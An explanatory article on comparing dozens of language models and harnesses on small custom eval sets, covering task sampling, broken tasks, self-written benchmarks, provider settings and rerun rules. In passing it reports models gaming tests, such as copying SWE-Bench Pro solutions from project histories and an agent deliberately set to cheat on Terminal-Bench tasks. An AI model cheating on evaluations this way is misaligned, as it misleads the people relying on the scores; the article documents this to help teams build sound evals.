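# Comparing dozens of language models on a small custom eval set, then choosing a harness: statistical and practical pitfalls

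## What a team does when it compares many models on its own tasks

A language model evaluation, or eval, is a test in which a model receives an input and a program or a person grades its output. Companies, research groups and open-source projects use evals to choose among the dozens of available models. Many of them write a fixed set of a few dozen tasks from their own work, called an eval set, run every candidate model on it, and then try the best few models in several harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools and context, returns errors to it and controls when it stops. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are two well-known harnesses for programming.

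The eval sets that teams build for themselves are small. Fullscript, a health-software company, built 36 tasks in 2026 from the code of a service that turns patients' lab results into health interpretations. Of these, 23 require a code change and 13 require a code review, a plan or an answer about the repository. The web framework Next.js publishes results on its own set, and the percentages in its table are consistent with a total of 28 evals. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures.

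### Why public benchmarks do not settle the choice

A benchmark is an eval set that many groups share. It stops being useful for choosing a model once the leading models all score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation. OpenAI's model announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench, leaving rivals little room to score higher. Scores on programming benchmarks also rise quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken, so some of the remaining failures may be the fault of the tests.

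Even when scores are below the maximum, the gaps between the leading models can be too small to guide a choice. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026. In *Lecture 12* of a course on training language models, Lambert notes that the tiny differences in their headline scores did not show which one to use.

Public tasks also leak into training data, so a model may pass them from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test for such leaks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair jobs from open-source Python projects. OpenAI probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description for certain tasks. One task was to stop the login code in Django, a Python web framework, from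 querying the database when the username is missing. Given the task's identifier and a fragment of its description, GPT-5.2 produced the fix, including the exact condition in the added line.

Public benchmarks may also differ from a team's own work. The SWE-bench tasks come from 12 Python projects. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, reports that public results did not represent the data-software company's codebase, which has several million lines in more than ten languages. Fullscript worries that a plausible but wrong output in its service can weaken clinical safety or break a data format that another system depends on. The Rails Foundation (2026), which supports the web framework Ruby on Rails, had heard many programmers praise AI on Rails code, but it commissioned evals on real Rails tasks because it wanted more than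 anecdotes to guide teams' choice of model.

Private tasks help more with leaks and poor fit than with saturation. The first three Claude models that Fullscript tried all did well on every task about recommendation logic. The company's explanation, which also applies to other teams, is that a set that mirrors everyday work consists mostly of work that good models can already do. In the current Next.js table, five of the 16 rows are at 100% and the lowest is at 75%.

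### One task, from prompt to grade

A task is one item in the eval set, including its instructions and grading rule. A run is one attempt by one model at one task (a "trial" in Anthropic's guide). Suppose a team gives the Django repair to a model in Codex. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex's inner loop in detail.

The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and a note on the working folder, followed by the task itself. One of the tools is a shell, which lets the model have commands run on the computer. The model replies with either a final message or a tool request. Here, it might first ask to print the file that holds the login code. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model might then request an edit, and after that a run of the project's existing tests.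 If a test fails, the harness adds the error text to the prompt too. When the text grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The loop ends when the model sends a message without a tool request.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, reduces all this to three procedures. Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$: the history so far, the files, the remaining budget. Before each step a stopping rule, $T_h$, settles whether the run goes on. If it does, harness $h$ uses its procedure $C_h$ to build a context $c_t$ from $s_t$, and model $m$ answers with a response $a_t$:

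$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

Here $\pi_m$ is the model's distribution over possible responses to that context, and $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". The remaining procedure, $U_h$, carries out the response, collects the result and updates the state, and then the cycle repeats. The model supplies only $\pi_m$; the harness and task supply the rest. The random draw is one reason two runs of the same model on the same task can end differently.

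After the loop ends, the team grades the result with tests that the model never saw. For the Django repair, some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. The others are regression tests, which passed before the change and must still pass. The run passes only if every test passes. Where no test can capture a good answer, many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Each evaluated model's score is the share of tasks it passed, or its mean grade if the team gives partial credit.

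A run therefore always tests a configuration rather than a model alone. A configuration is one model in one harness with its settings, such as how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. Simon Willison, a programmer who helped build smevals, a tool for small eval sets, uses "config" for a model together with its parameters, instructions or harness. The provider, meaning the company whose servers run the model, also matters, because several companies may serve the same openly available model and may not serve it equally well. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran each model only on its developer's own servers and switched off automatic fallback to other providers. Lambert counts the sandbox, the hardware and the grader, along with the model, as parts of what a score measures.

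(The word "harness" has a second use that causes confusion. Anthropic's guide also speaks of an evaluation harness, the infrastructure that launches all the runs and adds up the grades. That is separate software from the harness in which the model works.)

### Screening the models, then trying the harnesses

A team usually works in two stages. It first runs all the models in one harness, the screening harness, so that differences in score come from the models as far as possible. It then runs the top-scoring models in several harnesses and picks a configuration.

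Fullscript followed this outline on a small scale. It ran five models, three from Anthropic and two openly available Chinese ones, once on each of the 36 tasks in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 26, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24, and the others passed between 14 and 20. Fullscript then tested Sonnet alone in two harnesses. Sonnet passed 18 tasks in Claude Code and 22 in Pi, a deliberately minimal harness with four tools. The Belgian research center imec also compared harnesses. It reused an earlier article's 64 coding tasks, selected from SWE-Bench Pro, to compare Claude Code, Codex and Pi.

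Teams work in this order to save money. Suppose a team has 40 candidate models and 50 pass/fail tasks, and can afford one run per task. The first stage takes 2,000 runs. Testing the top five models in four harnesses takes another 1,000, for a total of 3,000. Testing all 40 models in all four harnesses would take 8,000. Sonnet cost Fullscript between 63 and 98 cents a task, depending on the harness, while Li and colleagues paid about $20 a task for Claude Opus 5 in one harness on a set of hard command-line jobs. At those prices, the two-stage approach would cost between about $1,900 and $60,000, and testing every combination between about $5,000 and $160,000.

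The saving depends on the assumption that a model which does well in the screening harness will do well in the others. Results from Li and colleagues, who compared five models in four harnesses, give reason to doubt it. Claude Opus 5 finished eight points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in one harness and thirty points behind it in another.

Some published tables don't use the screening design. In the Next.js table, the GPT models appear only in Codex and the Claude models only in Claude Code, which are the native harnesses shipped by the models' own developers. Models from several other developers appear in OpenCode, a third-party harness. The table fairly reflects how people use the products, but it ranks configurations, and no calculation on it can separate the model's contribution to a score from the harness's.

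### The score and the ability behind it

Suppose a typical model among the 40 has a true ability of 70%, meaning the score it would get in the screening harness over unlimited similar tasks and runs. On 50 tasks it would pass 35 on average, but it could easily pass 31 or 38. The score varies because the tasks may happen to be easier or harder for the model than usual, and because it may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next.

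*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of tasks. This isn't quite true of a set that a team wrote by hand, but the assumption lets the team estimate the size of the error. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true ability. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the measured score, and is built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of cases. For a model that passes 35 of the 50 tasks, the standard error is about 6.5 points and the interval runs from roughly 57% to 83%.

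Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks is meant for teams still building their first agent, whose changes have effects large enough for a small sample to detect. Anthropic adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder sets to reveal smaller effects. A team comparing forty models, many of them close in ability, has to detect small differences from the start. In three successive comparisons by Fullscript, Claude Sonnet in Claude Code passed 22, 24 and 18 of the same 36 tasks. The settings differed somewhat, so chance may not explain all of the variation, but Fullscript concluded that the noise of single runs still exceeded the gaps between its models.

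### Three questions for one table

People use a table of scores to find out which model is best, how good it is, and which model and harness to deploy. A table that is adequate for one of these questions may be useless for another.

Choosing the best model depends on the differences between scores. Hard tasks lower every score but may not change the order. The comparison is less useful when the top models score almost the same. Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, a results table from another web framework, has 11 model-and-harness rows, three at 100% and five at 97%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 32 tasks, in which case 97% means one failure. A reader can rule out the bottom rows with some confidence but can say very little about the order of the top eight.

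A model's score, as a measure of how good the model is, depends heavily on the difficulty of the tasks. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The second is harder to estimate, and a clear difference between two models on the fixed questions may not show which is better on the wider population. A team that cares about next month's work wants to know about the wider population. It also needs to know what counts as a pass. Next.js counts an eval as passed if any of four attempts succeeds, so a score of 100% there doesn't mean the first attempt will work. Nuxt reports a separate first-try rate, which for GPT-6.2 Astra is 84%, compared with a success rate of 97%. The highest of 40 measured scores also tends to overstate how good that model is.

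A team deciding what to deploy is choosing a configuration, and it has to weigh money, time and the consequences of a bad failure. Fullscript saw that this decision needed a different design from a test of the models alone. Its first comparison ran each Claude model in the setup its engineers would really have. When it added the two Chinese models, it switched off the add-on skills, which those models could not load, to isolate the model's contribution. Opus finished two tasks ahead of Sonnet in that second comparison, but Fullscript still made Sonnet its default because it judged the quality about equal and Sonnet had cost less than half as much in the first. Prices per token (the unit of text by which providers charge) can also mislead. At Databricks, Gaba and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 cost more per completed job than Opus 4.8, $2.09 against $1.94, although it is about 1.7 times cheaper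 per token. Sonnet read more and worked longer, and it passed 81% of the tasks, compared with 87% for Opus.

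## Choosing and checking the tasks

Before writing any tasks, the team should decide whether its score has to estimate performance on the set itself or on the wider population of similar tasks. NIST calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. How the team chose its 50 tasks matters only for generalized accuracy, which requires them to resemble the work they came from. If they don't, no later calculation can fully correct the estimate.

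### Drawing tasks from real work

The cleanest method is to list the work of the past few months and draw tasks from the list at random. Fullscript did something similar. It sorted six months of merged code changes by the part of the system they touched, and used the proportions to set the number of tasks in each family. It added its 13 non-coding tasks because much of its engineers' work never shows up as a code change.

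People who pick tasks by hand tend to choose ones that are memorable, such as a bug that took a week to fix, or easy to grade. Each may be a good task, but nobody knows how they differ from the rest, so a model that scores 70% on them might score 50% or 90% on the work as a whole. Drawing tasks at random within each family avoids this, provided that the team writes down in advance its grounds for rejecting a task and counts the rejections. If it rejects half of the planning tasks because no test can grade them, the score covers only the other half of that work.

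A team can still take extra tasks from a rare but important kind of work, as Fullscript did with changes to data formats, if it knows the true proportions. Let $w_f$ be the share of family $f$ in the real work and $\bar{x}_f$ the share of that family's tasks that a model passed. The estimate for the work as a whole is then

$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_f w_f\,\bar{x}_f$$

The weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose hard changes are 10% of the real work but 20 of the 50 tasks. Model A passes 27 of the 30 routine tasks and 8 of the 20 hard ones, while model B passes 24 and 12. B leads on the plain count, 36 to 35, but A leads 85% to 78% when each type of task is weighted by its share of the real work. A team that loses more money on a failed hard change than on a failed routine one might reasonably weight by cost instead, and then B could lead again.

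The set also needs tasks on which the tempting action is wrong. Anthropic gives the example of web search in its Claude app. If every task rewards searching, a model that searches for everything gets full marks, so Anthropic added questions the model should answer from what it already knows.

### Tasks that the current model failed

Anthropic's advice to start from real failures suits a team improving one agent. It's risky for a comparison, because the recorded failures usually come from whichever model the team has been using.

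Suppose two equally able models each solve 70 of 100 tasks, with 60 in common:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 60 | 10 |
| A fails | 10 | 20 |

If the team has been using A and keeps only the 30 tasks that A failed, A scores 0 and B scores 10 out of 30, or 33%. Adding other tasks reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With 20 randomly drawn tasks added, A passes about 14 of the 50 and B about 24, a gap of 20 percentage points between equal models. Rerunning A would narrow the gap, since some of its failures were bad luck. How much of the gap remains depends on how many of the ten tasks that only B solved A would fail consistently.

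Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect on an earlier generation of language models. They filtered four datasets against each of 18 models in turn, removing the questions that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representations. Filtering made the datasets harder for nearly every model. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the one used for filtering, and none rose. Even apart from this effect, the ranking changed with the choice of filter.

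Collecting tasks that models fail also collects broken tasks. Suppose that 10% of tasks are broken and no model can pass them. A model that passes 60% of the sound tasks fails 46% of the whole set, and about a fifth of those failures come from broken tasks. A model that passes 95% of the sound tasks fails only 14.5% of the set, but more than two thirds of those failures come from broken tasks. Audits of public benchmarks have found similar proportions. OpenAI examined the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, about 28% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of the examined tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases its experts audited.

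The current model's failures are still worth keeping in a separate file to see whether a replacement fixes them, but they shouldn't count in the ranking. To get harder tasks, a team can use a rule that doesn't depend on any candidate, such as choosing past incidents or changes that cross several systems. Fullscript's "boundary" tasks are an example, each with a trap such as an interface that a plausible patch can miss. A person's guess at difficulty is less useful. When NIST compared 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

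### Tasks and answers that a candidate wrote

Many teams ask a language model to draft tasks or reference answers, which gives that model an advantage if it is also a candidate. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for translation, translated all the texts and graded the results. Each model ranked itself first on the benchmark it had made. When the models only wrote the texts and an unrelated metric graded the translations, each model ranked on average 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the other models' texts. When the models also graded, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. These figures come mostly from languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models write repetitively, so the effect is probably smaller in English.

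When a model writes its own test, wrong reference answers seem to bias its score more than the questions do. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on mathematics and language-understanding questions that the models had written themselves. On a scale where 1 is the average score of the seven, a model gained about 0.10 on its own mathematics questions and 0.06 on its own language questions. They then changed one part of the test at a time, for instance by keeping human-written questions and replacing only the answer key with the model's. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, and the choice of topics and style of wording explained the rest. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the grader marks the repeated mistake as correct.

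The team should therefore have a person check every reference answer, or use answers that a program can verify. If it needs a model to draft tasks, it should use one that isn't being compared, or split the drafting among models from several developers. Yuan and colleagues had several models rephrase one another's questions, correct one another's answers and contribute to a joint benchmark. On average, this raised the correlation with a human-made benchmark from 0.655 to 0.833.

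Tasks taken from a repository can have the same bias without anyone noticing. If engineers used Claude Code to write the merged code, a Claude model wrote many of the reference fixes and perhaps the tests. The team should record which model, if any, helped with each change, and check whether that model does unusually well on those tasks.

### Tasks that don't separate the models

Tasks that every model passes or every model fails don't affect the ranking, but removing them can make a lead look larger. Suppose that all the models pass 30 of the 50 tasks, and that A passes 40 in total and B passes 38, so A leads by 4 percentage points. If the team deletes the 30 shared passes, A has 10 out of 20 and B has 8 out of 20. The lead grows to 10 percentage points, although A still passes only two more tasks than B.

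Whether to delete such tasks therefore depends on the purpose of the score. A team that only wants to rank models saves money by replacing them with harder ones, but a team that wants to know how much of its work a model can do should keep them, because easy tasks are part of that work. Easy tasks can also expose rare mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that models still made real mistakes on old benchmarks where people had blamed the remaining errors on faulty answer keys.

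One pass per model is weak evidence that a task is too easy. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, remove a task as saturated only when every latest-generation model solves it five times out of five. They removed two tasks under this rule in the update to version 4.0.

If every model fails a task, the task itself should be checked first. Anthropic says that with the leading models, a pass rate of zero over many runs most often means the task is broken. If the task is sound, it can't help with the current choice, but it's worth keeping for future models.

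Near-duplicates are harder to spot. If ten tasks in a set of 50 come from the same database migration, a model that misunderstands the migration tool may fail all ten and lose 20 percentage points for a single misunderstanding. The team should group tasks that share a source change, a set of files or a likely cause of failure, and keep one or two from each group. Any related tasks that remain also make the usual standard error too small.

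### Broken tasks and the audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Even carefully reviewed benchmarks can contain many broken tasks. Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0, its makers spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had an AI agent try to cheat. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, some with more than one. In 16 tasks, the tests didn't match the instructions. For example, one grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention. Twelve tasks had broken because an outside dependency, such as a software package or a website, had changed. Eight had faults in the environment, often too little time or memory.

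The team repaired the tasks and compared 19 configurations on the old and new versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points. Five tasks went from pass rates of 15% or less to more than 50%, and they accounted for 62.7% of all the movement on the repaired tasks. One of them, which asks for a program that works in both C and Python, went from 5% to 80%. Three of the repaired tasks had a pass rate of zero across all configurations before the repair, and none did afterwards. Some pass rates fell because the old tests had accepted wrong answers.

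The ranking barely changed. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.958, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.881 to 0.979. With 19 configurations, that corresponds to a typical move of about one and a half places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code moved the most, by three places, and also had the largest gain in score.

One reason for this stability is that most defects in the tasks affect all the models. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of program efficiency, includes a simulation in which 15% of the answers in the key are wrong. Every model is graded against the same wrong answers, so much of the error cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Treating the errors as separate for each model overstated the spread they cause in the score differences by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

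Some defects do favor particular models. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compared 16 systems that turn questions into database queries, before and after correcting the answer key, and the ranking changed substantially. Two former leaders each had 14 answers go from right to wrong, the most of any system, while another had only three. Anthropic describes a similar fault in tasks from the evaluator METR. The instructions asked for a certain score, but the grader required the model to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. A defect can also affect a single harness. Buchanan and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer Z.ai, which found that Claude Code crashed on Terminal-Bench 2.0 because a standard system package was missing. By Z.ai's account, fixing this and other problems in the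 environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

If nobody has audited a task set, a reasonable starting guess is that between a tenth and a third of its tasks are broken. OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro was about 30%, although a team that writes tasks about its own code may do better. If 15 of 50 tasks are impossible, a perfect model scores 70%, so the team can't read the score as the share of its work that a model can do. Broken tasks probably don't change the broad order of the models, but they may change the order of models with similar scores, and the team is usually choosing among those. On 50 tasks, two defects that happen to favor the same model raise its score by 4 points, and a shift of even three places in the ranking can decide which models reach the harness stage.

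### Checks before the first score

Most of these defects are cheap to find before any candidate runs. For each task, the team should do the following:

1. Ask two people who know the work to read the task separately. They should agree on what would pass, and everything the grader checks should follow from the instructions.
2. Run the tests on the untouched starting files, where they must fail, and on the reference solution, where they must pass. Fullscript admitted no code task without this check, and also confirmed that an empty answer failed.
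3. Try a plausible but incomplete solution and a correct one that works differently from the reference. The incomplete one should fail and the unusual one should pass. OpenAI found many tests in SWE-Bench Pro that would get one or the other wrong, partly because the original programmers had written them to check one specific change.
4. Measure the time and memory that the reference solution needs, and allow a margin. Buchanan and colleagues allowed at least 1.5 times the need.
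5. Fix the versions of outside software, and run the reference solution again just before the comparison. This catches tasks that have broken since the team wrote them.
6. Search the task's environment for the answer, including the commit history and files left by earlier runs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions from the projects' histories.

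A language model can do much of the initial checking. In *Every benchmark is broken*, a research fellow at Fulcrum, which makes auditing tools, describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task. Claude rated the test coverage of 15 tasks as low. The fellow judged two of these to be false alarms and lacked the expertise to check three others. Buchanan and colleagues used a more elaborate AI workflow, which caught 71.4% of the tasks that the new version repaired, and 57.1% of its flags were correct. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the workflow had helped to choose the repairs. A person still has to decide each case, and some defects will be missed.

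When the instructions and the tests conflict, the team can change either. Buchanan and colleagues usually loosened the test, because stating what it requires in the instructions can reveal part of the solution.

Trial runs also reveal defects, but repairing them selectively can bring back the bias from collecting failures. If the team reads only its favorite model's failures and repairs only those tasks, that model gains an unfair advantage. The team should read failures and suspicious passes from several models, settle each case without regard to which model benefits, and discard the trial runs. Terminal-Bench has a useful rule for defects found later, which is to rerun every model if the instructions, files or resources change, but only regrade the saved outputs if the tests alone change.

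### Setting aside the confirmation set

Before the first scored run, the team should set aside some of the checked tasks as a confirmation set. It should keep these tasks out of all selection and tuning and use them only once, to measure the finalists, because the winning score in the screening is usually too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates the excess at 3 to 4 points for the leaders on two public benchmarks of 50 tasks each.

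The split should be random within each family, so that both parts have the same mix of work. Near-duplicates have to go in the same part, or a prompt tuned on one task will also help with its near-duplicate in the confirmation set. With 75 checked tasks, a team might screen on 50 and hold back 25. Each task it holds back makes the screening a little noisier, but the team needs those tasks for an unbiased measurement later.

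After the split, nobody should run a candidate on the confirmation tasks or consult them while adjusting a harness. A NIST program announced in July 2026 applies the same principle on a larger scale, testing models on data their developers can't see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). A team that has already run its candidates on all its tasks can build a confirmation set from work finished since then, using the same task families, proportions and checks.

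## Running and grading every model on equal terms

Once the tasks are fixed, the team has to test 40 models that come from different developers, run on different companies' servers and accept different settings. If a provider cuts off one model's answers, or a judge grades another's leniently, the scores change in a way that looks like a difference in ability. On 50 tasks with one run each, three spoiled runs can lower a model's score by 6 percentage points.

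### Settings for each model

Some conditions should be identical for every model, such as the instructions, the time limit and the machine. Others depend on the model, and forcing one value on all of them puts some at a disadvantage. Moonshot AI, which develops the openly available Kimi models, kept hearing of odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these came from wrong sampling settings. The company's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and top-p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens.) A team that set the temperature to 0 for all 40 models, hoping for repeatable results, would run Kimi K2 Thinking outside the settings its developer supports.

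| Setting | Value to use | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated version, never an alias such as "latest" | Exact identifier, dates of the runs |
| Provider | The developer's own servers, or one named company | Company that answered each request |
| API type | The one the developer recommends | Name and version |
| Reasoning effort | A level chosen before the first run | Level, tokens used, cost |
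| Sampling | The developer's recommendation | Temperature, top-p |
| Output limit | High enough that models rarely reach it | Number of answers that reached it |
| Time limit | The same for all, with a wide margin | Duration, number of timeouts |
| Machine | The same processors and memory for all | Guaranteed and maximum memory |
| Retries | One written rule for all | Every retry and its cause |

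Small differences in wording and temperature seem to matter little on simple questions. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that runs public benchmarks independently, compared four programs for running GPQA-Diamond. Each used differently worded instructions, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch then tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on the benchmark's 198 questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied about as much when Epoch repeated one setup unchanged.

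This doesn't prove that prompts have no effect. A score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points. On 50 tasks the standard error is about 6 points. A team that tries several prompts for each model and keeps the best score is therefore mostly selecting lucky runs, and it favors whichever model gets the most attempts. It should settle on one prompt and leave it alone. (The harness as a whole has a much larger effect, up to 15% for one model in Epoch's account.)

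The API type can also matter more than the prompt. Most providers accept requests in a common format, OpenAI's Chat Completions, which lets a team connect 40 models with the same code. Epoch cites OpenAI's report that its newer Responses API raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. It also cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax of a 23-percentage-point difference between its own API and the common format on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Both developers were reporting on their own products, but even a quarter of MiniMax's difference would exceed most gaps between leading models. A likely cause is lost reasoning, because some models need their earlier reasoning sent back to them with each new request. Kimi's API now checks that this happens.

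### The same model on different servers

Epoch found that the choice of provider affected scores more than any other part of how it accessed the models. It ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond through a range of providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. It retried each failed request up to three times and scored any remaining error as a wrong answer. All five models' scores varied by provider.

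Many of the causes were unrelated to the models. Some providers returned rate-limit errors. Others returned empty or truncated answers, or enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. On this benchmark gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for an answer, and several providers didn't allow that many. Epoch sent its requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many providers. In one case, Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct effort level from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

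Providers also served the newly released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch explains that new releases often come with bugs that providers fix over time. This biases comparisons against new open models, because closed models usually run on their developers' servers from the first day, while an open model released last week may run on a third party's unfinished installation. If a new open model scores badly, the team should test it again some weeks later before rejecting it. Using the developer's own servers avoids much of the problem, but Epoch notes that they often come with weaker guarantees of data security, which is a serious drawback when the tasks contain a company's private code.

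Moonshot addresses the same problem with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests that anyone can run against a provider. The first test checks that the provider enforces the right sampling settings. Later, a five-minute image-reading test catches broken image input, and long mathematics problems from the AIME 2025 competition expose memory bugs and excessive compression of the model, faults that may not show up in short answers. Another test checks whether the model requests tools at the right moments and in the right form. Moonshot publishes reference scores from its own API for comparison, including 98.4% on the AIME problems.

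The full procedure took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, but a team can do a small version in an afternoon. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a faithful copy of a model that scores 98.4% should miss about one problem in every two passes. If it misses four in a single pass, the provider is almost certainly at fault. This check will detect truncated answers and ignored settings, which do the most damage, but not a loss of 2 or 3 points.

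### What "high" effort buys

Many models have a reasoning effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. Each developer defines its own levels, so "high" may let one model write three times as many tokens as another.

Token use can differ widely even between two models from one developer. In the leaderboard runs for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet also had trouble staying within its output limit and sometimes ran out of time. A setting that allows longer outputs might have helped, but the maintainers had not switched it on. A limit that doesn't affect one model can therefore make another fail several tasks. The maintainers now allow eight hours for every task, and leading models rarely or never reach that limit.

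Epoch AI's *terminal bench* page reports that some harnesses set the reasoning effort themselves, or adjust it during the run, in ways that an evaluator can't see or correct.

The team can set fair budgets in two reasonable ways. It can run every model at its developer's default settings, which shows what an ordinary user would get, and publish the tokens, cost and time next to the score. Or it can decide the most it would pay and wait for one task, say $3 and an hour, and run each model at the highest effort that usually stays within both limits. The second way suits a purchasing decision better but requires trial runs to find each model's effort level. With 40 models, defaults are more practical for the screening. The team can then treat different effort levels of the finalists as separate configurations.

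### Memory, processors and time of day

When a model works through a harness, its score also depends on the machine that runs its commands. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits. The strictest gave each task exactly the memory and processing power in its specification and killed any run that exceeded them, even for a moment. The most generous had no cap, and its success rate was 6 points higher. That gap is as large as the biggest difference between identical runs reported in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus.

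The gain had two causes. Raising the cap to three times the specification cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of runs, but the score stayed within the noise because most of the runs this saved failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the model use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

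Memory limits can favor one model's approach over another's. On a Terminal-Bench task that requires fitting a statistical network, some models begin by installing the standard Python data science packages. With little memory, the installation crashes before they write any code. Other models implement the mathematics themselves and succeed within the same limit. Extra memory helps less on lighter tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

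Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system kills the run. The gap should be large enough that brief spikes in memory use don't kill runs, but small enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the specification worked. A small team can just run the eval on machines like the ones its engineers will use, since it wants to know how the models perform there.

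Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it hasn't measured the effect. A team that runs model A on Monday morning and model B on Monday night can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the time of day. Running all the model-and-task pairs in one random order, spread over several days, requires no extra runs and tests every model at a similar mix of times.

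### When to rerun a failed run

Either the model or the infrastructure may cause a run to end without a result. The team should rerun it only if something outside the configuration ended it. If the model had the agreed resources and still didn't finish, the run counts as a failure.

| What ended the run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Rate limit, server error or lost connection | Rerun |
| Test machine failed to start | Rerun |
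| Grading program crashed | Regrade the saved output |
| Provider cut the answer off below the agreed output limit | Rerun |
| Model reached the agreed output, time or memory limit | Failure |
| Refusal, invalid tool request or endless repetition | Failure |

Timeouts are the hardest failures to classify, because the model may have been slow or the provider may have stalled. If the harness logs how long it waited for each reply, the team can subtract unusually long waits from the total time.

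A script should classify the runs from the logs before anyone sees the grades. Otherwise people look for excuses for surprising failures and accept surprising passes, and every needless rerun gives the model another chance. A model with a 70% chance of passing each task would score 91% on average if the team reran each failure once. A rerun should also start from fresh files, so that the model can't build on its earlier attempt.

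Deleting crashed runs from the total is no better, because crashes are rarely random. Suppose a model passes 35 of 50 tasks and would fail the five that need the most memory. If those five crash and the team deletes them, the model scores 35 out of 45, or 78% instead of 70%, and is no longer graded on the same tasks as the other models. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a similar problem with an LLM judge. Gemini 3.5 Flash initially returned no verdict for 15 requests, which came from only nine of the 250 tasks. After repeated retries, seven requests still had no verdict, all from three tasks.

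If errors persist after, say, three reruns, the team has to decide how to treat them based on its purpose. Epoch counted persistent errors as wrong answers when it was testing providers, but it normally clears all errors before reporting a score on its public benchmark pages. A team that plans to use the provider can count the failures against the configuration. A team that is still comparing models should switch to another provider and rerun all of that model's tasks there.

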